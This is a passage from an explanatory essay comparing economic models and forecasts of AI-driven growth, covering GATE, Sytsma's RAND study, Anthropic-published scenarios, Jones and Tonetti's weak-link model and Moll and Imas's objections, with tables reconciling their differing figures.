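*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to that regime. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. The paper divides work into small tasks of differing complexity and lets machines take over ever more complex ones. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, people may always have enough work and wages may rise forever, but if there is a limit, machines eventually reach it. Cunningham reports that growth rises to about 18 percent a year in the simulation where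 machines take 20 years to reach the limit. In the simulation where they take five, output doubles every four years, which is about 19 percent a year. Faster automation therefore affects when fast growth begins much more than how fast it is.

The best-known result of this kind comes from *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a larger model that links economic growth to growth in computing power. In the model, the world invests part of its output in chips and in research on chips and software. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the remaining computing power runs "digital workers" that do them. This raises output, which pays for more chips. Tasks that AI can't yet do hold output back, though less severely in the default settings than the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume.

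Epoch AI reports that, on those settings, growth passes 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. Cunningham's summary dates the 30 percent rate to 2035. The default run also has world output growing 23 percent in 2027, which the modelers call extremely unlikely. They therefore added three optional assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt whether AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose a task to AI never move to another. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

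GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes its growth projections too low. But Epoch AI notes that the model also lets software replace people at every task, when in practice much of that work would need robots, and this pushes the projections up.

GATE puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI contrasts this with Stargate, OpenAI's plan for $500 billion of data centers. Even if developers capture less of the value and investors are doubtful, the model's figure is still about 15 percent of world output. Epoch AI takes the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but also allows that investors may see obstacles the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Either way, GATE's early dates depend on spending that did not happen.

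Growth can reach double digits without full automation. In the extreme case from Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), published by an institute of Anthropic, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. American GDP is then growing 15 percent a year and is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Physical work stays as it is, and faster research contributes very little. The scenario ends in 2030, largely because it leaves out robots, so it doesn't show whether 15 percent growth would last. If AI took over half of cognitive work and then stopped improving, growth would slow once output reached its new, higher level. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any of their scenarios.

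*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, finds much lower growth from equally capable machines. It compares two imagined futures for an economy like that of the United States between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI can replace them and copy itself, and each AI worker does the work of one to ten people. Across many runs of the model with different inputs, Agent World grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Its average growth was 4 to 6 percent a year, while AI in Tool World added only about 0.2 points.

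The inputs that mattered most were the share of output invested in computing and the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing could run. These are the same two quantities, investment and price, that set the growth rate in the simple example. Sytsma let investment in computing range from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP, far below the levels in GATE, and allowed for AI workers that need very large amounts of hardware. Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World in about 2 percent of the runs. When AI made up at least 90 percent of researchers, Agent World's growth rate exceeded Tool World's by 25 percentage points a year or more by 2045.

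Sytsma also estimated that bringing Agent World forward by one year would be worth roughly 60 percent of a year's GDP, with wide uncertainty. Few other published figures bear directly on the cost of a delay. The estimate is close to an upper bound for this model, because Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the problem of controlling AI and that the economy adjusts without friction or political backlash. People who propose a pause usually do so because they doubt the first assumption.

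### Land, energy and materials

Machine workers would remove labor as a fixed input, but others, such as land, would remain. Korinek, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, suggests that computers, robots and human labor may become relatively cheaper while energy, food and housing become more expensive. If an economy needs more of some scarce input to grow, the supply of that input will eventually limit output, however many machine workers it builds.

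Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today and that this share isn't noticeably rising. Suppose it stays at 5 percent after machines replace labor. Capital's share then rises from about 33 to 95 percent, and long-run growth follows a simple rule:

growth of output = growth of TFP / (1 − capital's share)

With TFP growing 1 percent a year and a fixed number of workers, output grows 1.5 percent a year before automation and 20 percent after it. A resource share of 10 percent would halve the 20 percent rate. The result also depends on the share staying constant, which requires producers to keep finding ways to use less land and energy per unit of output. If they can't, the share climbs toward 100 percent and growth slows to a halt.

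The physical limits to growth are distant. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals are common in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so anyone with enough energy can extract them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if resource efficiency never improved. At 30 percent a year, that would take less than 18 years, so these limits rule out permanent explosive growth but leave room for a temporary period of it.

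It is harder to say how quickly people and machines could build the power plants, mines and factories. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu think that twice that peak rate is plausible when AI can help with the building. But China was catching up and could copy what richer countries had already designed and tested, which an economy at the frontier could not do.

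They also roughly estimate the chance that some other bottleneck will limit growth. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and has met one new limit in that time, when population stopped rising with output. A standard rule for predicting rare events from a short record gives a 40 percent chance of another limit before growth rises a further tenfold. They believe the true chance is much lower, partly because machine workers could multiply fast enough to bring a period of explosive growth anyway. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because there is only one past case to learn from.

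### From a possible rate to a date

All these models give growth rates that depend on AI reaching certain abilities, and none can establish when it will. Epoch AI says in its guide to GATE that the results are not its own forecasts. Ege Erdil, who started the project, has said that he does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, he said that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer" and that the model itself might be wrong.

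Erdil's other statements from 2025 suggest how much longer. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* puts the chance that AI will be able to do all remote work within ten years at around 30 percent. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil said AI that could directly replace a remote worker would arrive around 2045. So in 2025 Erdil, a leading author on the model with the highest growth rate, thought the conditions for that growth were probably decades away. AI has advanced quickly since then, and he may have changed his mind.

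Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They considered nine objections and judged most unlikely to prevent it. Several unlikely obstacles can still add up to a serious one, and some of these share a cause. For instance, if people couldn't trust AI to work unsupervised, they might keep a quarter of all tasks for themselves, which could hold growth well below 30 percent.

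Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation, another of the nine, to delay the effects of AI rather than prevent them. As an example, they cite England's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. But smugglers carried both abroad from the 1780s on, and the government had given up by the 1840s. The comparison applies better to a ban by one country than to an agreement among all the countries able to build advanced AI.

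People in the AI industry have been more willing to predict growth rates for the near future. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of 30 percent. These are personal predictions without a published model, so nobody can check the assumptions behind them. Insiders may know more than economists about what the next systems can do, but they have no special insight into how fast hospitals and building firms will change, and many of them profit from high expectations. They also disagree with one another. Sytsma cites a figure of about 5 percent from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

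A delay could greatly reduce output even if full automation is decades away. Suppose that a one-year pause in 2027 moved full automation from 2045 to 2046, and that growth jumped from 2 to 30 percent a year once it arrived. The pause would reduce output very little for the first 18 years. After that, the world economy would be about a fifth smaller than without the pause, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

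## Why the forecasts lie so far apart

Forecasts of growth from AI differ several hundredfold between economists who expect a one-time gain and those who model full automation. The table compares ten forecasts, nine from Cunningham's collection and one from Sytsma's study for RAND. The two highest were published as total growth rates, so the table shows them minus growth without AI, assumed to be 2 percent a year for a rich country and 3 percent for the world.

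| Forecast | What it measures | Period | AI it assumes | Excess growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP, US | ten years | tools of 2024, profitable on 4.6% of tasks | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | productivity and GDP, US | to 2035 | generative AI that changes a tenth of the economy | 0.15 |
| IMF | TFP, Europe | five years | nearly the same as Acemoglu | 0.2 |
| OECD (2024) | TFP, US | ten years | tools that cut costs by 30% on affected tasks | 0.25 to 0.6 |
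| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | ten years | similar tools, profitable on 30% of tasks | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs | labor productivity, US | ten years after wide adoption | generative AI for work of middling difficulty, no robots | 1.5 |
| Bank for International Settlements | GDP | ten years | none in particular; borrows a boost of 1.5 points | about 2.5 |
| Sytsma, "Agent World" | GDP, economy like the US | 2025 to 2045 | AI workers that replace people and copy themselves | 2.6 (median), 3.8 (mean) |
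| Korinek and Suh | output, rich country | rate reached as automation is completed over 20 years | AI that can do every task | about 16 |
| GATE | world output | rate reached by 2035 | AI that takes over most tasks within 20 years | about 27 |

### Unlike figures in one column

Part of the spread comes from the choice of measure. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) forecast is a point higher than Goldman Sachs's, although it borrowed Goldman Sachs's figure of 1.5 points. That figure is for labor productivity, which already includes the effect of extra equipment. The BIS economists appear to have entered it into their model as a gain in total factor productivity, so the model added that effect again.

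Mixing time periods can cause larger errors. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Anton Shenk compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and calls this a 25-fold difference. But 0.71 percent is a ten-year total, while 18 percent is a yearly rate. Acemoglu's forecast works out to 0.071 percent a year, so the ratio is about 250.

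The two forecasts are somewhat closer when both are measured as excess GDP growth per year. Korinek and Suh's is about 16 percentage points a year. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.56 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.09 to 0.16 points a year, so Korinek and Suh's figure is between 100 and 170 times as large.

Shenk also contrasts Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points with the OECD's half a point or so, and attributes the difference to institutions. AI can read medical images well, for example, but a hospital using it must deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurance codes. These obstacles are real, but they explain less of the gap than he suggests. The OECD's ranges for labor productivity, the measure Goldman Sachs used, go up to 0.9 points in its 2024 forecast and 1.3 in its 2025 one. Goldman Sachs's ten-year period also starts only after AI is widely adopted, so its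 forecast doesn't depend on AI spreading fast.

The "quadrillion" in the essay's title is the sum of the yearly gaps between the forecasts from 2026 to 2035. Shenk's wording, that the gap "nears a quadrillion dollars" by 2035, sounds like the difference in output in that year alone, which is much smaller. His chart applies each growth rate to American GDP, which is about $32 trillion in 2026 according to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). Nine years of 30 percent growth would raise this to about $340 trillion in 2035, while Acemoglu's path would reach a little under $39 trillion, a gap of about $300 trillion.

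Even that total requires growth to jump to 30 percent immediately, while GATE's 30 percent is for 2035. If growth instead rose evenly from 2 percent in 2026 to 30 percent in 2035, the ten-year gap would be about $280 trillion. Two forecasts with the same growth rate for 2035 can therefore differ more than threefold in the output gained by then.

Acemoglu's own formula can give a much larger result if its terms are defined differently. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments on how much faster consultants, data analysts and managers work with newer models, and projects the improvement over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 percent) by the productivity gain on those tasks (175 percent) and labor's share of costs (57 percent). This gives an overall productivity gain of about 20 percent, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's.

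Better models account for only a small part of the increase. The calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23 percent, the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate, which alone makes the result more than four times as large. It also uses a rise in output per hour where the formula requires a fall in costs. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour costs 64 percent less per unit, and a saving can never exceed 100 percent. Using the 64 percent saving and restoring the 23 percent gives a ten-year gain of 1.7 percent. The gain would be about 7 percent if firms could profitably automate every exposed task. That is possible if models become cheap enough, but it would have to be justified separately.

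### One model, three sets of assumptions

A comparison is cleaner within one model, which keeps the country, period and measure of output the same. Korinek and colleagues modeled the American economy up to the start of 2030, assuming it would grow 2 percent a year without AI. They divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. How much AI adds to output depends largely on three inputs: the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of instances of those tasks that people or firms do with AI, and the productivity gain on each of those instances.

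The gain is given as a natural logarithm, so 0.30 means 35 percent more output for the same cost, 0.45 means 57 percent more, and 0.80 means a little more than twice as much.

The scenarios start from nearly the same point in mid-2026. Data on how people use Claude at work suggest that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks. Korinek and colleagues set adoption at 10 percent, well below the 18 percent of firms that reported using AI in late 2025, because a firm that uses AI does so for only some of its work. Multiplying 14 percent by 10 percent gives the share of the country's work that involves AI, about 1.4 percent. By 2030 this share reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent, depending on the scenario.

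The starting gain per task, between 0.30 and 0.45, comes from field trials and studies of leading firms. An estimate based on conversations with Claude is 1.6, or about five times the output. The gain stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario and rises to 0.80, half the Claude estimate, in the extreme scenario.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Extreme divided by modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
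| Share of tasks AI affects | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Gain per instance (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 | 20 |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% | 20 |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 6.4 |

The ratios in the last column are not in the paper but can be calculated from its inputs and results. No input differs by more than a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but the product of the inputs differs by a factor of 20, as does the gain in GDP. Two economists who disagree only a little about each input could therefore produce forecasts that differ by a factor of 20.

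Forecasters also have reason to raise or lower all three inputs together. A more reliable model can do more kinds of work, firms will trust it with more of that work, and it will save more time on each piece. But people who are optimistic about AI's abilities can still expect modest adoption and gains. Combining the extreme scenario's share of affected tasks with modest values for the other two inputs gives a product of 0.03, an eighth of the extreme scenario's 0.24.

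The two ratios of 20 match closely partly by luck, because other inputs also change between the scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI works alone in half the instances where it is used, and one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, AI works alone in 90 percent of instances, and no new tasks for people appear. Replacing workers with machines requires more capital, which raises GDP further. In the substantial scenario, for instance, TFP is only 3.1 percent above the no-AI path, but the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger, which brings the GDP gain to 8.3 percent.

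The supply of that capital matters almost as much as any of the three main inputs. If investors provide it reluctantly, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent, and if they provide any amount at today's rate of return, the gain rises to 43 percent. Unemployment also reduces the gain. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent because displaced office workers struggle to find other jobs and their wages adjust slowly. If their wages fell immediately to the level at which employers would keep these workers, GDP would be 36.6 percent above the no-AI path, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

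A single scenario can also yield several different growth figures, all correct. The 2.1 points a year that MIT Stone Center gives for the extreme scenario is average TFP growth over six years. Over the same period, GDP grows an average of about 4.7 points a year faster than without AI. In the final year alone, it grows 13.4 points faster, more than six times the TFP figure.

### Where the published forecasts fit

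Acemoglu's inputs, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.27, multiply to 0.012, the same as in the modest scenario, but he expects the gain to take ten years rather than six. Aghion and Bunel's inputs multiply to 0.12, about halfway between the substantial and extreme scenarios, and they also spread the gain over ten years. This gives 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, not far above the substantial scenario's 0.51.

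Korinek and colleagues place Aghion and Bunel in the substantial group, along with Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Penn Wharton. Penn Wharton is a doubtful fit, because in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), AI raises GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035, a smaller gain than the modest scenario reaches by 2030. Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with models of full automation, such as GATE and the one by Korinek and Suh.

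The paper's limits matter when comparing it with those models. It leaves out robots and stops at 2030, so even in its extreme scenario AI affects only cognitive work, which employs 62 percent of American workers. Its inputs for 2030 are assumptions, and it doesn't estimate how likely they are. Anthropic, which published the paper, sells AI and supplied the data on Claude used to set the starting share of affected tasks. But the equations and inputs are public, and anyone can replace them in an online version.

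Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about the plausible range. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

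Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save, then ran the model on each person's answers. The median result for 2030 was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 percent. Respondents did not forecast GDP directly, and only 3,259 of them answered all the questions needed for the model. The results also depend on how the questions describe work. Respondents' answers about eight tasks, such as bookkeeping and negotiating a contract, implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. But when cognitive workers considered their own jobs, their median answer was that AI would be able to do the work that fills 27 percent of their hours. With that figure, AI would affect about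 17 percent of the economy's tasks, fewer than in the modest scenario.

### What the forecasters still disagree about

The largest remaining disagreement is about which AI to forecast. The low estimates assume AI with roughly the abilities of recent models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the high ones assume AI that matches people at every task and improves itself. A low forecast for the tools of 2024 and a high one for fully capable AI could therefore both be right. Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, in a working paper described by ProMarket, argue that economists give too little weight in their models to how fast AI spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach.

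In an October 2026 interview cited in a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected when he wrote his analysis, but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt them in production. Of the three inputs, he now has reason to raise the share of tasks AI can affect, but sees less reason to raise adoption.

The modest and extreme scenarios differ more in adoption than in either of the other inputs, and past technologies suggest different timelines. The Penn Wharton Budget Model based its timeline on the commercial web and cloud computing. Shenk notes that electrification took 40 years and computerization 20, but adds that AI might speed up its own adoption by handling compliance work and regulatory paperwork. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the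 next year or two would show how quickly abilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising. The difference will take longer to appear in GDP, because his scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

Even forecasters who agree about AI's abilities could still disagree about growth. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, yet their baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is growth of only 4 or 5 percent a year. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The extreme scenario's growth rate of 15.4 percent is logarithmic, equivalent to 16.6 percent in ordinary terms or a little over 16 percent per person, so they would narrowly lose the bet in that scenario.

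Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy and speed up research enormously. People have to keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI makes cheaper. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Cyberattacks that use AI must not destroy much of the gain.

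The models' structures differ most in how they treat research. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI's effect on research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because physical work still limits the pace of research. Their model also leaves out a feedback loop in which better research produces better AI, which speeds up research, so they describe their estimate of AI's effect on research as probably a lower bound.

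The remaining disagreement is about how well the economy can use abundant AI work while other work still needs people. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so scarce human work limits output. Published estimates of this elasticity range from below one to above one. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists this kind of dependence between tasks among the assumptions that separate high forecasts from low ones. The elasticity doesn't appear in Acemoglu's formula because it hardly affects the result when AI changes only a small part of the economy. It matters much more in forecasts where AI does most of the work.

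## Whether work that AI cannot do holds growth back

When AI makes some tasks almost free and people still do the rest, total output depends on how well the tasks AI does can substitute for the tasks people do. A hospital short of nurses gains little from unlimited software. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied this idea to AI, writing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones, one of the three, now calls such tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much weak links slowed past growth and to project how much they will slow growth with AI.

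### What an elasticity below 1 does

The usual tool is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). In its simplest form it divides the economy into tasks that AI improves and all other tasks:

Y = [s × Z^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Z is the output of the tasks AI improves, and X is the output of the other tasks. All three equal 1 today. s is the improved tasks' share of GDP today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between Z and X. When σ is below 1, output requires both kinds of task, so no amount of Z can replace X.

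At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / (s/Z + (1−s)/X)

Suppose a team needs 100 hours for a project and spends two of them on programming. If programming takes no time, the project still needs 98 hours, so the team can complete about 2 percent more projects a year. In the formula, an infinite Z makes s/Z zero, and output rises to 1/(1−s).

Jones used software as his example in a talk in May 2026. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2 percent richer (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02).

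For other elasticities, the gain is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows output as a multiple of today's if part of the economy became free and unlimited.

| Share that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

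If the elasticity σ were 1, every entry would be infinite. The choice of elasticity makes little difference for software, but if AI takes over half of the economy, the gain could be 19 percent or 700 percent depending on the elasticity. Jones's published essay also gives the 19 percent figure. According to Conversable Economist, he calculated that GDP would rise by that much if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he took to be half of the economy's inputs.

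These numbers are too pessimistic because they assume that nothing else changes, so the people whose work AI takes over stay idle. Suppose cognitive labor, other labor and capital each receive a third of GDP, and σ is 0.3. Free cognitive work raises output by 19 percent if the displaced workers stay idle, but by about 48 percent if they all move to the remaining jobs and do them equally well. New investment would raise output further.

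A low elasticity also makes failures more damaging. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites Jones and Tonetti's finding that for tasks worth 1 percent of GDP, a tenfold rise in productivity raises output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold fall immediately cuts it by 68 percent. The formula gives that 68 percent loss at σ = 0.2, but a loss of only 8 percent at σ = 0.5.

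### How low the elasticity is

Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, which they marked as preliminary. They appear to have lowered it to 0.2 for the working paper they issued in November, judging by Neely's figures.

Jones and Tonetti rely mostly on indirect evidence from estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and recent papers have found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can hand whole tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

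They also point to the share of income that goes to computers. Information technology earned about 3.7 percent of private business income before the dot-com boom and 4.3 percent at its peak. The share has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If the elasticity were above 1, so much more computing at lower prices would have raised the share. The share shrinks when the elasticity is below 1, because the price then falls faster than the quantity grows.

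This is good evidence about the kinds of work computers did until recently, but weaker evidence about AI, because the share would rise again if computers took over tasks that people are now paid to do. The data also date from 2024 or earlier, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI.

Some economists expect much faster growth from partial automation. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. At σ = 0.2, making 30 percent of the economy free would give a one-time 9 percent increase in output. Growth as fast as GATE's would require much easier substitution between tasks, a great deal of new investment, or both.

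### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti divide past productivity growth into improvements in machines, improvements in people at a given task, and everything else. A task moves from people to machines when machines become the cheaper way to do it. If machine prices fall smoothly, the switch itself saves nothing, because both methods cost the same that day. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. (This may fit AI less well. A new model that can suddenly do a job for a few dollars brings a gain at once.)

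Their main equation is:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (growth of machine productivity − growth of human productivity)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at tasks and all other sources. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the March draft gives 1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, where every number except 0.35 is in percent or percentage points a year. The baseline contributed at most −0.1 points, and machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. Across sectors, this gap ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computer manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti write that a college graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than one in 1950.

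They then estimate that the economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The weak links would have limited the gains from improving machines on the same few tasks, so most growth came from giving machines more tasks.

The calculation depends heavily on estimates from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti had list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By this count, machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the finding almost disappears.

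If they are right, growth without AI could be well below 2 percent. Automation has accounted for most productivity growth since 1950, and AI may now be its main form. An economy that stopped automating new tasks would lose part of its ordinary growth as well as any acceleration.

### Growth to 2040 and after

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines, and the machines then take over more tasks in both production and research. They choose most of the model's inputs to match American history since 1950. They also assume that people get 0.5 percent better at a given task each year, and that new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows.

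In one of their two scenarios, machines keep improving at the pace of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The approximate years in the table come from comparing the March draft with his May 2026 slides, which have newer results.

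| | History continues | Moore's Law Everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth around 2030 | close to 2% | 7.3% |
| Growth around 2040 | 2.3% | 13% |
| Growth around 2060 | 2.6% | explosive |
| Growth around 2080 | 3.0% | explosive |
| Income around 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |

In the slow scenario, income is about 15 percent above the old trend around 2060 and 38 percent above it around 2080. If growth without AI would be 2 percent a year, a one-year delay would reduce output in 2040 by roughly 0.3 percent in the slow scenario and about 11 percent in the fast scenario.

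The fast scenario begins around 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, but the American economy has grown much more slowly. If the same path began in 2026, growth would reach 13 percent around 2046.

The simulations are also sensitive to the inputs. In the fast scenario, the March draft projected growth of 9.6 percent in 2040 with an elasticity of 0.3, while a later version projects 13 percent with an elasticity of 0.2. A lower elasticity should slow growth in this model, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too. Results for the slow scenario have changed less. In Jones's slides from February, income around 2060 was 19 percent above trend, compared with 13 percent in March and 15 percent in May.

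After 2100 the result depends on whether any work always needs people. Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities in each scenario. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth rises for decades and then falls toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline case, people always do some work but their share of tasks shrinks toward zero. With the March draft's inputs, growth in the slow scenario then climbs very gradually toward 19 percent. The three paths are almost the same for the first 75 years, so no one could tell from the next few decades of data which one the economy is on.

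Jones and Tonetti disagree with the economists who expect a one-time gain from AI, though their estimates for the 2030s are similar. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI improves a fixed set of tasks and then stops adding to growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each gain funds research that automates more tasks, so growth accelerates for at least 50 years. If their model is right, a delay would postpone gains that grow over time, and the delayed economy would not catch up after a decade or two.

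Jones makes the same argument without the mathematics in "A.I. and Our Economic Future". In the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the weak links. According to the translation, Anthropic approached Jones when the essay was already in proofs, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026. He expected slow growth before he took the job, and the rate he expects is far below the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic's chief executive has mentioned.

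### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. They show that a textbook growth model, like the models of full automation, produces it once machines replace labor. But they object that such models rest on five unstated assumptions, all of which must hold for growth to reach double digits within 10 to 15 years.

Automation has to be fast and cover the whole economy, but historically it has been slow even where the technology seemed nearly ready. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defense research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

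Fast growth also depends on people continuing to spend heavily on whatever AI automates. This is the elasticity argument from the customer's side. If software and legal advice become nearly free and households spend the savings on housing, restaurant meals and childcare, the fast-growing sectors shrink as a share of the economy. Moll and Imas list several things that could absorb the spending, including "messy jobs", scarce physical inputs and "relational goods". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined the relational sector as goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Better machines cannot supply these, because buyers want a human to be involved.

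Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, investors' reluctance alone would cut the GDP gain by about a third.

The gain from AI depends partly on whether cyberattacks that use AI destroy much of it. This is more than a minor worry because an economy that needs every link loses far more when one breaks than it gains when one is strengthened. Neely gives the example of a newly installed router in Arkansas that, without any attack, overloaded the aviation network and halted flights across the United States. Jones similarly concludes that weak links slow the benefits of AI in general but may bring its harms sooner.

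Finally, AI has to automate research and make technology itself improve explosively.

A short burst of growth would not require every condition on the list. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent in a single year with no robots and almost no contribution from faster research. The list is more convincing for growth that stays in double digits, because growth from automating office work alone would end once that work was automated. Even then, multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions would exaggerate the difficulty. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But they are related, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere.

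Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5 percent a year "a much more reasonable baseline", but they did not get the figure from a model. They say it is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous, so it is best read as a judgment about an economy where AI advances very quickly and some of the five assumptions fail. The figure lies between Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios for 2040, nearer the slow one. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and they add that GDP may miss some of what people gain from AI.

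### Coey: a model built for older machines

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) replies to an early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which AI made output 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey thinks the paper measures past automation well but contains nothing specific to AI, and that an economist from ten years ago would recognize every part of it.

Several of Coey's objections concern how ideas turn into better machines. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the tasks that hold output back, because that is most profitable. This challenges the model's assumption about how far machines lag behind on the hardest tasks. However, inventors had the same incentive in the past, and the historical record already reflects their efforts, so the objection holds only if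 AI makes research easier to redirect than it used to be. Coey also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself.

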